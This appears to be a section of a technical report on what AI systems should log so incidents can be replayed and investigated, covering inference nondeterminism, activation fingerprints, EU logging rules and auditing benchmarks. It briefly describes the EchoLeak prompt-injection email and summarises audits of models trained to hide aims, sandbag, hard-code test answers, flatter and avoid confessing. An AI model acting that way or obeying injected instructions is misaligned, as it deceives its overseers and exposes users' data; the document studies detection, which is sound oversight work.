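A standard language model has no hidden memory of this kind, because it can recompute everything it needs from the tokens so far. The log then has to contain exactly those tokens, including text that the user never saw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping the system prompt, the content of web pages and tool responses, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software that assembles the prompt. Its example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email with hidden instructions make the model reveal confidential data. To establish why the model complied, investigators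 would need the email as the system read it and the intermediate prompts. A link to a web page isn't enough either, because the page may change before anyone investigates.

Some systems keep learning while in use, so one copy of their weights is not enough. If a robot with the maze agent's 3.5 million weights updated them once a minute and saved every version, it would need 20 gigabytes of storage a day. It could instead save the weights once a day along with the data for every update, but to recover the versions in between, an engineer would have to repeat the updates exactly, as in a training run.

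An engineer can recompute the internal variables without repeating the agent's random choice of actions. Even if the agent chose between two actions with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the log records which one it took and what it observed next, so she can feed the recorded observations or tokens through the network. To run the agent again and get the same choices, she needs the random seed and the sampling settings, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes both in its list for reconstruction. If the network itself contains randomness, such as noise added to its weights to encourage exploration, she needs the seed or the noise even to recompute from recorded inputs.

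### Rounding and batch size

Even with a complete record, the replayed activations may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In bfloat16, for example, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. (Processors usually keep more digits while adding, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.)

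A processor that repeats the same calculation normally adds numbers in the same order. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets identical results. The order changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the company says that nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers mainly because their load, and so their batch size, varies. According to a forum summary of the company's article, standard software gave 80 different answers when the company ran one prompt 1,000 times. Software designed to add in the same order at every batch size gave the same answer every time.

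Hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results for bfloat16. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the models always took the most probable token. Reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem. 32-bit numbers largely prevented this but take twice as much memory.

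These figures understate how reliable replay is, because each model in those experiments generated its own text and then continued from it. Suppose a model gives the token "left" a score of 5.00 and "right" a score of 4.99. A rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse the order, and the two runs then continue from different text. An engineer replaying a log would feed in the recorded "left" whichever token scored higher, so both runs would process the same text and their activations would differ only by rounding.

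The available measurements suggest that those differences are usually small. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared a 7-billion-weight model's hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. They were similar enough to be identified by a statistical test, with high probability, as coming from the same model. Quantised copies of the model, which store the weights with fewer digits, gave much larger differences. An investigator should therefore use the weights at the precision the system ran at, even if a more precise copy exists.

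A replay can produce the same text as the original run but different activations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across repeated runs because they can vary even when the chosen token stays the same. Such variation could matter when an explanation depends on a narrow margin, for instance if a probe outputs 0.51 in one replay and 0.49 in the next.

Rounding errors affect recurrent agents more, because an error in the state carries over to the next step. If an error of 0.0001 grows by 10% per step, it is still below 0.001 after 20 steps but reaches about 1.4 after 100. Saving the state at regular intervals helps here too, because each saved state resets the error to zero.

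An exact replay of a language model is possible, but the log has to describe the computer as well as the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists the hardware model and the batch size at each forward pass among the things to record. The batch size is one integer per step, so it takes about as little storage as the text itself. A developer can leave it out if the software gives the same result at every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, the software from Thinking Machines Lab does this but makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and its results still depend on the type of processor. That paper presents software that gives identical results across processor types, which would help an investigator who no longer has access to the original hardware.

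### Checking that a replay is right

A recorder can store a small amount of data about the activations and use it later to check whether a replay matches the original run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* calls storing all activations infeasible and suggests keeping a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data, for one set of activations late in the network. Nearly everything the network computed earlier feeds into those activations, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole replay is correct.

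A hash is useless if the replay is only approximately right, because changing a single bit changes the whole code. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more tolerant fingerprint,

f = P × a

where a is a list of activations at one token and P is a random matrix that reduces it to a much shorter list. Someone with the same P can compute the fingerprint of the replayed activations and measure how far apart the two are. If a developer reduced Qwen3-8B's 4,096 numbers to 32, for example, each fingerprint would take 64 bytes instead of 8 kilobytes. The paper developed the method to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run, but an incident investigator has much the same problem. Neither a hash nor a fingerprint lets her recover the original activations, so she still needs the inputs and the weights.

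### Deleted models and private inputs

Weights take little space compared with activations. Qwen3-8B's weights take about 16 gigabytes, as much as its residual stream for 54,000 tokens. When a model is unavailable, as in the Hugging Face investigation, policy is a more likely reason than storage. A company may also be unwilling to give its weights to outsiders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers let investigators work with the model on site or through a restricted connection, using the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident.

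Inputs are harder to keep because they may contain private information. A care robot's camera films people in their homes, and an assistant's log may contain its user's emails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some customers to store nothing, so a replay may be impossible from the start for those customers.

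A short retention period is a particular problem when people notice harm before any monitor does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If someone reports an incident on day 40 and the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the investigator has nothing to replay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends a default period that the company can extend when an investigation begins. It also recommends longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

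Storing activations instead of inputs would not necessarily protect privacy. The maze agent's channels show where the cheese is, and a home robot's channels might show where a person is. Early layers may preserve much of the original image. Storing only a few late activations would reveal less, but they would also be less useful for explaining the agent's behavior.

### Activations for a live alarm

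A monitor that has to stop a robot before it hits someone needs the activations while the robot is moving. In PyTorch, a deep-learning library, an engineer can attach a function called a hook to a layer. The hook runs every time the layer produces an output, and it can save the activations or pass them to a probe. The recorder in nnx-ppo does a similar job.

Saving the activations is slower than reading them. The program has to copy them from the graphics processor to main memory, convert them to a storage format, and write them to disk. Garcia and colleagues found that the conversion took on average 4.3 times as long as the writing. A live alarm can avoid most of this work if the probe runs on the same processor as the network and sends out only its score. The recorder can also keep the last 30 seconds of full activations in memory and write them to disk only if the alarm sounds. At 10 steps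 per second, 30 seconds of activations from the maze agent's middle layer take up 39 megabytes.

Another possibility is to compress the activations as they arise, as *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* did in 2020 for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and place it. One network extracted features from the robot's observations, and another used them to choose whether to approach, grasp or retract. The researchers collected the first network's 256 activations over 2,000 demonstration episodes and trained an autoencoder to compress them into 50 numbers and reconstruct them. They call those 50 numbers the robot's internal state.

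They then gave the internal state to the network that chose the behaviours. With the original features alone, this network took about 2,000 episodes to succeed 80% of the time. With the internal state added, it took about 700. The internal state alone also took about 700, although the final success rate was slightly lower. The internal state's 50 numbers therefore contained most of what the robot needed to choose a behaviour, and at four bytes each they would take 200 bytes per step instead of 1,024.

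The method was meant to speed up training, and the results leave some doubt about using it in a recorder. When the researchers plotted the internal states, the three behaviours merged into one another, so a person could not easily read the behaviour from the plot. They also kept adjusting the autoencoder while they trained the second network. In a log, the same number could then mean different things in different weeks, and an engineer would need to know which version of the autoencoder had produced it. The autoencoder had also learned from successful demonstrations, so it may have compressed unusual states badly, and those are often the ones an investigator cares about. It is therefore better to store compressed states in addition to the inputs than to replace the inputs with them.

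### What laws, standards and researchers ask for

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but the appliedAI Institute notes that it gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

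The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

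Two standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that connects such logging to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the first had reached its final draft and the second was out for comment. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard of this kind, companies that follow it can presume they meet the part of the Act it covers.

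Both standards are organised around events. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project entry for ISO/IEC 24970, describes its subject as the "logging of events in AI systems". The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring after sale. According to its introduction, it sets requirements for determining exactly which events to log, and another clause covers reassessing that choice over time. None of its clause titles mentions activations or weights, and "input data" has its own clause only in the part on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces).

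An event log can be useful without supporting a replay. The entry "obstacle detected" in the draft standard for robots' ethical black boxes is an event, and it tells an investigator roughly why the robot turned. To recompute a trained network's activations at that moment, she needs every observation since the last saved state, including the uneventful ones. Researchers' proposals come closer to this:

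| Source | What to keep | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 of the AI Act | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Not enough unless the events include all inputs |
| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | All inputs and outputs, model version, seeds, settings, and access to the model | Enough for an approximate replay |
| *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* | Hardware model, batch sizes and a hash of some activations, among other things | Makes an exact replay possible and checks it |
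| *DiFR* | A compressed fingerprint of the activations at each token | Checks an approximate replay |
| *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection* | Activations, compressed into a learned internal state | Available at once, but loses detail |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* covers the inputs and the model thoroughly but does not list activations among the information to keep. This omission is reasonable for a language model whose developer preserves the weights, because an investigator can recompute the activations. The list would be less adequate for a robot whose network is recurrent or keeps learning, unless the developer also saved the recurrent state and each version of the weights.

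Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and propose guidelines and a reporting template. Until such requirements exist, developers have to decide for themselves whether a future investigator should be able to replay the system. They have to decide before deployment, because no one can recompute an observation that wasn't stored.

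## How can a choice of variables be tested before it is needed?

An engineer who chooses which variables to record is predicting that they will help explain a future failure. Waiting for real accidents is a slow way to test that prediction, and even after an accident, nobody may know the true cause. She can test it sooner on systems where the cause is known because someone put it there. Researchers have built small networks around known mechanisms and trained language models to hide particular aims, and they can use both to measure how often people and methods find the right answer.

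### Networks with a known mechanism

A tool called Tracr converts a program directly into the weights of a network, so the network's mechanism is known. But most of the weights are zero, which makes the network very unlike a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow such programs. They assigned each step of the program to one part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its value on a different input, and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would when the matching step was replaced in the same way.

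That penalty alone does not stop the other parts from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned unit holds 3x. Two other units hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. The output is right for every x, and swapping the assigned unit's activation has the right effect. But at x = 1, replacing the activation of the unit that holds x with its value at x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output.

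They produced 86 small transformers this way and used 16 of them to compare five methods of finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. The two best methods were ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output, and a gradient estimate averaged over several steps. A gradient estimate without the averaging did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these networks were very small.

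In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested more methods on a similar network, which completes a sentence with the right name. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it, so ranking connections at random would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection and measuring the effect | 0.28 |
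| Plain gradient estimate for each connection | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate averaged over several steps, varying the activations | 0.81 |
| Learned mask that removes many connections together | 0.74 |
| Plain gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 |

Patching did worse than random ranking here, even though many studies treat its results as the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. But this result comes from only one network. ACDC, which also measures effects by intervening, was among the best methods on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks, where the plain gradient estimate was poor. An engineer who relied on either benchmark alone could easily pick the wrong method for her own network.

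A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. A person adding 17 and 25, for example, carries a 1. If a model does the same, replacing its stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change its answer from 42 to 32. The table shows how often such swaps gave the predicted answer at each method's best layer.

| Variable and model | Directions learned for that variable | Selected units | Selected sparse autoencoder features |
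|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Llama 3.1 | 84% | 82% | 67% |
| The carry, Llama 3.1 | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| The carry, Gemma 2 | 35% | 43% | 44% |

Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary units on average across their tests, which is another reason to store raw activations. The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret, because the models may add without using one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved on these results. Combining several methods helped in the search for circuits, as did dropping components whose measured effects were unstable.

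Gupta and colleagues' networks each perform only one small task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will.

### Learning to search

Methods like ACDC start from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, asked whether a program could learn to search for circuits in general, and trained one by reinforcement learning. Its environment is GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections between components. A gradient method first picks the 3,000 connections that look most important for a behaviour. The agent then removes connections in batches until it decides to stop, and earns reward for a smaller circuit as long as the circuit stays faithful. Faithfulness is

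f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and KL_cut is the same measure with every connection cut. If cutting everything gives 4 nats and a circuit gives 0.4, its faithfulness is 0.9.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, four variants each of only three tasks: supplying a name, completing a range of years and naming the next argument in a program's documentation. He then tested it, without further training, on seven new behaviours. For six of these, earlier researchers had used other methods to identify the responsible attention heads and sometimes feed-forward layers.

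| New behaviour | Connections kept by the frozen agent | Connections kept by ACDC | Known components found by the frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 | 67 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 163 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 103 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 108 | 5 of 5 |
| Syllogism with opposites | 779 | 155 | 9 of 9 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 217 | 3 of 3 |
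| Capitals of countries | 753 | 113 | none identified |

The agent found 42 of the 44 known components, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers, and 628 randomly chosen connections would touch nearly all of them. This check also doesn't measure how many unrelated components the circuit includes. Khadka's other controls are more convincing. The behaviour collapsed when he removed the circuit from the full model, and random circuits of the same size were not faithful at all.

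The faithfulness of the frozen agent's circuits ranged from 0.997 for pronouns to 0.83 for the simple syllogism. Brief extra training on each new behaviour raised the syllogism circuit's faithfulness to 0.92 and cut it to 290 connections. ACDC's circuits were still smaller for all seven behaviours, although its circuit for capitals reached a faithfulness of only 0.72. Khadka acknowledges that his agent neither finds smaller circuits nor uses less computation than existing methods. He claims only that a program can learn a search procedure that carries over to new behaviours.

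A more basic limitation is that the search needs pairs of prompts that do and don't produce the behaviour, so someone must already have noticed the behaviour. The search can help identify which heads to record for a known kind of error, but it is of little use for an error nobody has seen.

### Audits of planted aims

An auditing game is closer to the investigation of a real incident, where investigators don't start with such pairs. One team trains a model to have a hidden aim or behaviour, and auditors try to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game where the model had a hidden aim related to reward hacking.

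People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers also pooled the findings of many. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. A recorder on a deployed system would not normally hold training data.

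Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used human auditors and five models. Two of the models hid abilities during tests, and the other three were innocent, with only harmless oddities. The saboteurs planted in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) had no training in concealment.

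| Audit | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI agents | Chat, interpretability tools and training data | 13% success alone, 42% when pooled |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat only | 35.5% success |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and a tool that samples many raw text completions | 58.0% success |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 3–4 people, 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompting and probes on activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
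| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 3–4 people, 80 person-hours | Also allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an AI agent | Anthropic's usual audit methods | All 3 saboteurs found, neither of 2 innocent models flagged |

In the first phase, Taylor and colleagues' auditors missed one of the two deceptive models and flagged all three innocent ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one model, but they also responded to the harmless oddities. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the false alarms are a reason to include innocent systems in any test of a recorder. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't penalise false alarms in the same way, since their investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

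Tools that used a model's activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on some others. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Similarly, a recorder could store the right variable and still not help. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of such evidence.

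*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes isolating a planted behaviour by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. An investigator can do this only if someone saved the earlier weights.

### A test of three records

None of these audits compares what investigators can learn from different logs of the same failure. The test proposed below is meant to make that comparison.

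Engineers plant known faults in a range of agents. One robot's network might treat shiny floors as empty space, another might fail to clear its memory between tasks, and a third might have learned to exploit its reward. As a check, the engineers run each agent from the same starting state with the fault removed and confirm that the failure disappears. Some cases have no fault in the network at all, only a dirty camera or an unlucky random action. Each investigator then receives one of three records of a failure:

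| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Basic | Inputs and outputs |
| Selected | Inputs, outputs and the activations on the engineer's list |
| Replay | Everything needed to recompute any activation, including the weights and recurrent states |

Three different investigators examine each case, one with each record, so nobody sees the same case twice. If investigators do no better with the selected record than with the basic one, the list was not worth storing. The replay record contains at least as much information as the selected one, but investigators might still do worse with it under a time limit, because they have to decide what to compute. A fourth group could receive the same number of activations as are on the list, chosen at random, to show whether the engineer's choice matters.

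The engineers write down the correct cause before the test starts. Investigators give a probability for each cause they suspect. The score has separate parts for correct causes, false causes and time. It includes false causes because an investigator who blames everything would find every correct cause. A case that an investigator hasn't solved by the time limit should stay in the results as unfinished, because dropping it would make diagnosis from a poor record look faster than it was.

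The number of cases depends on how small a difference the test should detect. Suppose investigators find the cause in 50% of cases with the basic record and 70% with the selected one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are 0.5 and 0.7 and p is their average, 0.6. The two terms in the bracket come to 1.36 and 0.57, so n is 1.93² / 0.04, or about 93 cases. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 60% would take about 388. The formula treats the groups as independent. Since all three groups examine the same cases, an analysis that compares results case by case may need somewhat fewer.

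Testing three records on each of 93 cases takes 279 investigations. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, the whole test would take about 13,400 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work for one person. AI agents would therefore have to do most of the investigations, and people would repeat a sample to check that the records rank in the same order when people use them. Running the agents many times on a few faults would not replace testing more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues have 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours, so even a very precise average is weak evidence about how the tools would do on a fifteenth.

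### Faults that nobody planted

The main objection to this test is that engineers can plant only the faults they think of. Variables that explain every planted fault may be useless for diagnosing a new kind.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours and only one of two methods of training models not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training methods. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. If a change in training method can affect the success rate this much, a new kind of fault could well affect it more.

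One reply is to hold out whole classes of fault. The engineer might choose her variables using only faults of perception and memory, then test them on reward exploits, and repeat this with each class held out. Splitting 93 cases among four classes leaves about 23 in each, so a success rate of 70% in one class would have a margin of about 19 points either way. She would need more cases to say which class her list fails on. Someone also still has to imagine the held-out faults. Practical limits can narrow the choice further. Khadka left out induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, because its circuit in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidate connections and his agent could handle only 3,000.

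A recorder can also keep a random sample of the variables that are not on the list. For the small Atari agent, a random 2% of its activations is 1,370 numbers per frame, or about 5.5 kilobytes, slightly less than the frame itself. If a new fault shows up in only one activation, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. If it shows up in 100, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against faults that affect many units but a poor one against faults confined to a few. (The objection has much less force against the replay record, since an investigator can use it to compute variables that nobody thought to list.)

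### Building the variables in

The engineer can also change the agent so that she knows in advance which variables matter. A network with an interpretable bottleneck computes every decision only from a narrow layer of named variables, such as the distance to the nearest person or whether the gripper is holding something. The recorder stores that layer.

A variable can carry information that its name doesn't cover. If the distance to a person is a decimal number, a network could learn to store 2.000 metres when the person is on the left and 2.001 when they are on the right. The log would look correct but leave out something the robot was using. Information can also bypass the named variables by any other route to the output. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar problem in networks trained without their second penalty, where parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. Adding the penalty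 largely fixed this when they tested by swapping activations, but setting activations to zero still revealed some effects from outside the circuit.

There is limited evidence on how much such designs reduce performance. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every swap test on the validation data and still gave the right outputs, so at that scale the imposed structure did not reduce accuracy. But each network had one small task for which the researchers already had a correct program, and nobody has such a program for a care robot. The simulated arm that worked from 50 compressed numbers succeeded only slightly less often, but a person could not easily read those numbers, and making them readable might have reduced its success further.

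Larger agents can have named variables between modules instead of inside one network. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, studied agents with separate modules for perception, memory, planning and action, and logged what went into and out of each module. With these logs, they could trace one navigation agent's improvement, from 39.4% to 44.9% success on new episodes, almost entirely to a change in how it processed observations. However, the AI programs redesigning the agents made only partial use of the logs. The logs also don't record what happens inside the modules, which rely on large pretrained models.

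Zhou and colleagues compared modular agents with one another, so their results don't show how much performance an agent loses by being modular. To measure that, an engineer would train the same agent with and without the bottleneck, using several random seeds for each, and compare their returns. The comparison should include situations that the named variables don't describe. In the version of Pong where agents changed tactics as their score approached 40, a bottleneck containing only the positions of the balls and paddles would have made that strategy impossible, unless the network encoded the score in those positions.
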